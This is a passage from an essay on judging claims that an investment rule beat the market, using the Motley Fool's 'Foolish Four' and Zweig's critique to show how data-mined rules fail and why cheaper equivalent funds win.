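When someone claims that a rule has beaten the market for 30 years, the most useful question is when somebody first wrote the rule down. In the 1990s the investment website The Motley Fool promoted a rule called the Foolish Four. One version took the five lowest-priced of the high-dividend shares in the Dow Jones index, dropped the cheapest, put 40% of the money in the next cheapest and split the rest among the other three. In *False Profits*, Zweig (1999) reports that the rule beat the S&P 500 by an average of 10.1 percentage points a year over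 the 25 years to 1997.

The S&P 500 returned about 13% a year over that period, so the Foolish Four would have ended with about 8.5 times the index's wealth. That falls short of 20 even if somebody had chosen the rule in 1973. If its inventors tried only ten versions and the other nine lost everything, the average across the ten is below 1. A second version, which used the square root of the share price, did even better on the same data. Zweig and a money manager then found that shares whose names repeat no letters had beaten the market by 1.3 percentage points a year for nearly 20 years, and by six points if the investor bought only the smallest companies. The promoters of the Foolish Four disavowed it less than a year and a half after Zweig's article.

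Zweig advises investors to insist on a sensible explanation of why a rule works and good data from before and after its discovery. The explanation may matter less than he thinks, because Chen and Dim's computer search did about as well as the finance journals without using explanations. The data from after the discovery matter more. If somebody found a rule last year by searching old prices, its betting record starts at 1 today, regardless of its results over the last 30 years.

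An investor can judge the claim that the cheaper of two otherwise equal funds is better without a forecast or a track record, because the cheaper fund dominates the other. She can read the fees in the prospectuses, but she also has to check that the funds follow the same index and that moving her money wouldn't trigger a tax bill or a sales charge. If she instead tested the claim by betting on one fund against the other, a fee gap of about one percentage point a year would take some 300 years to multiply her stake by 20.
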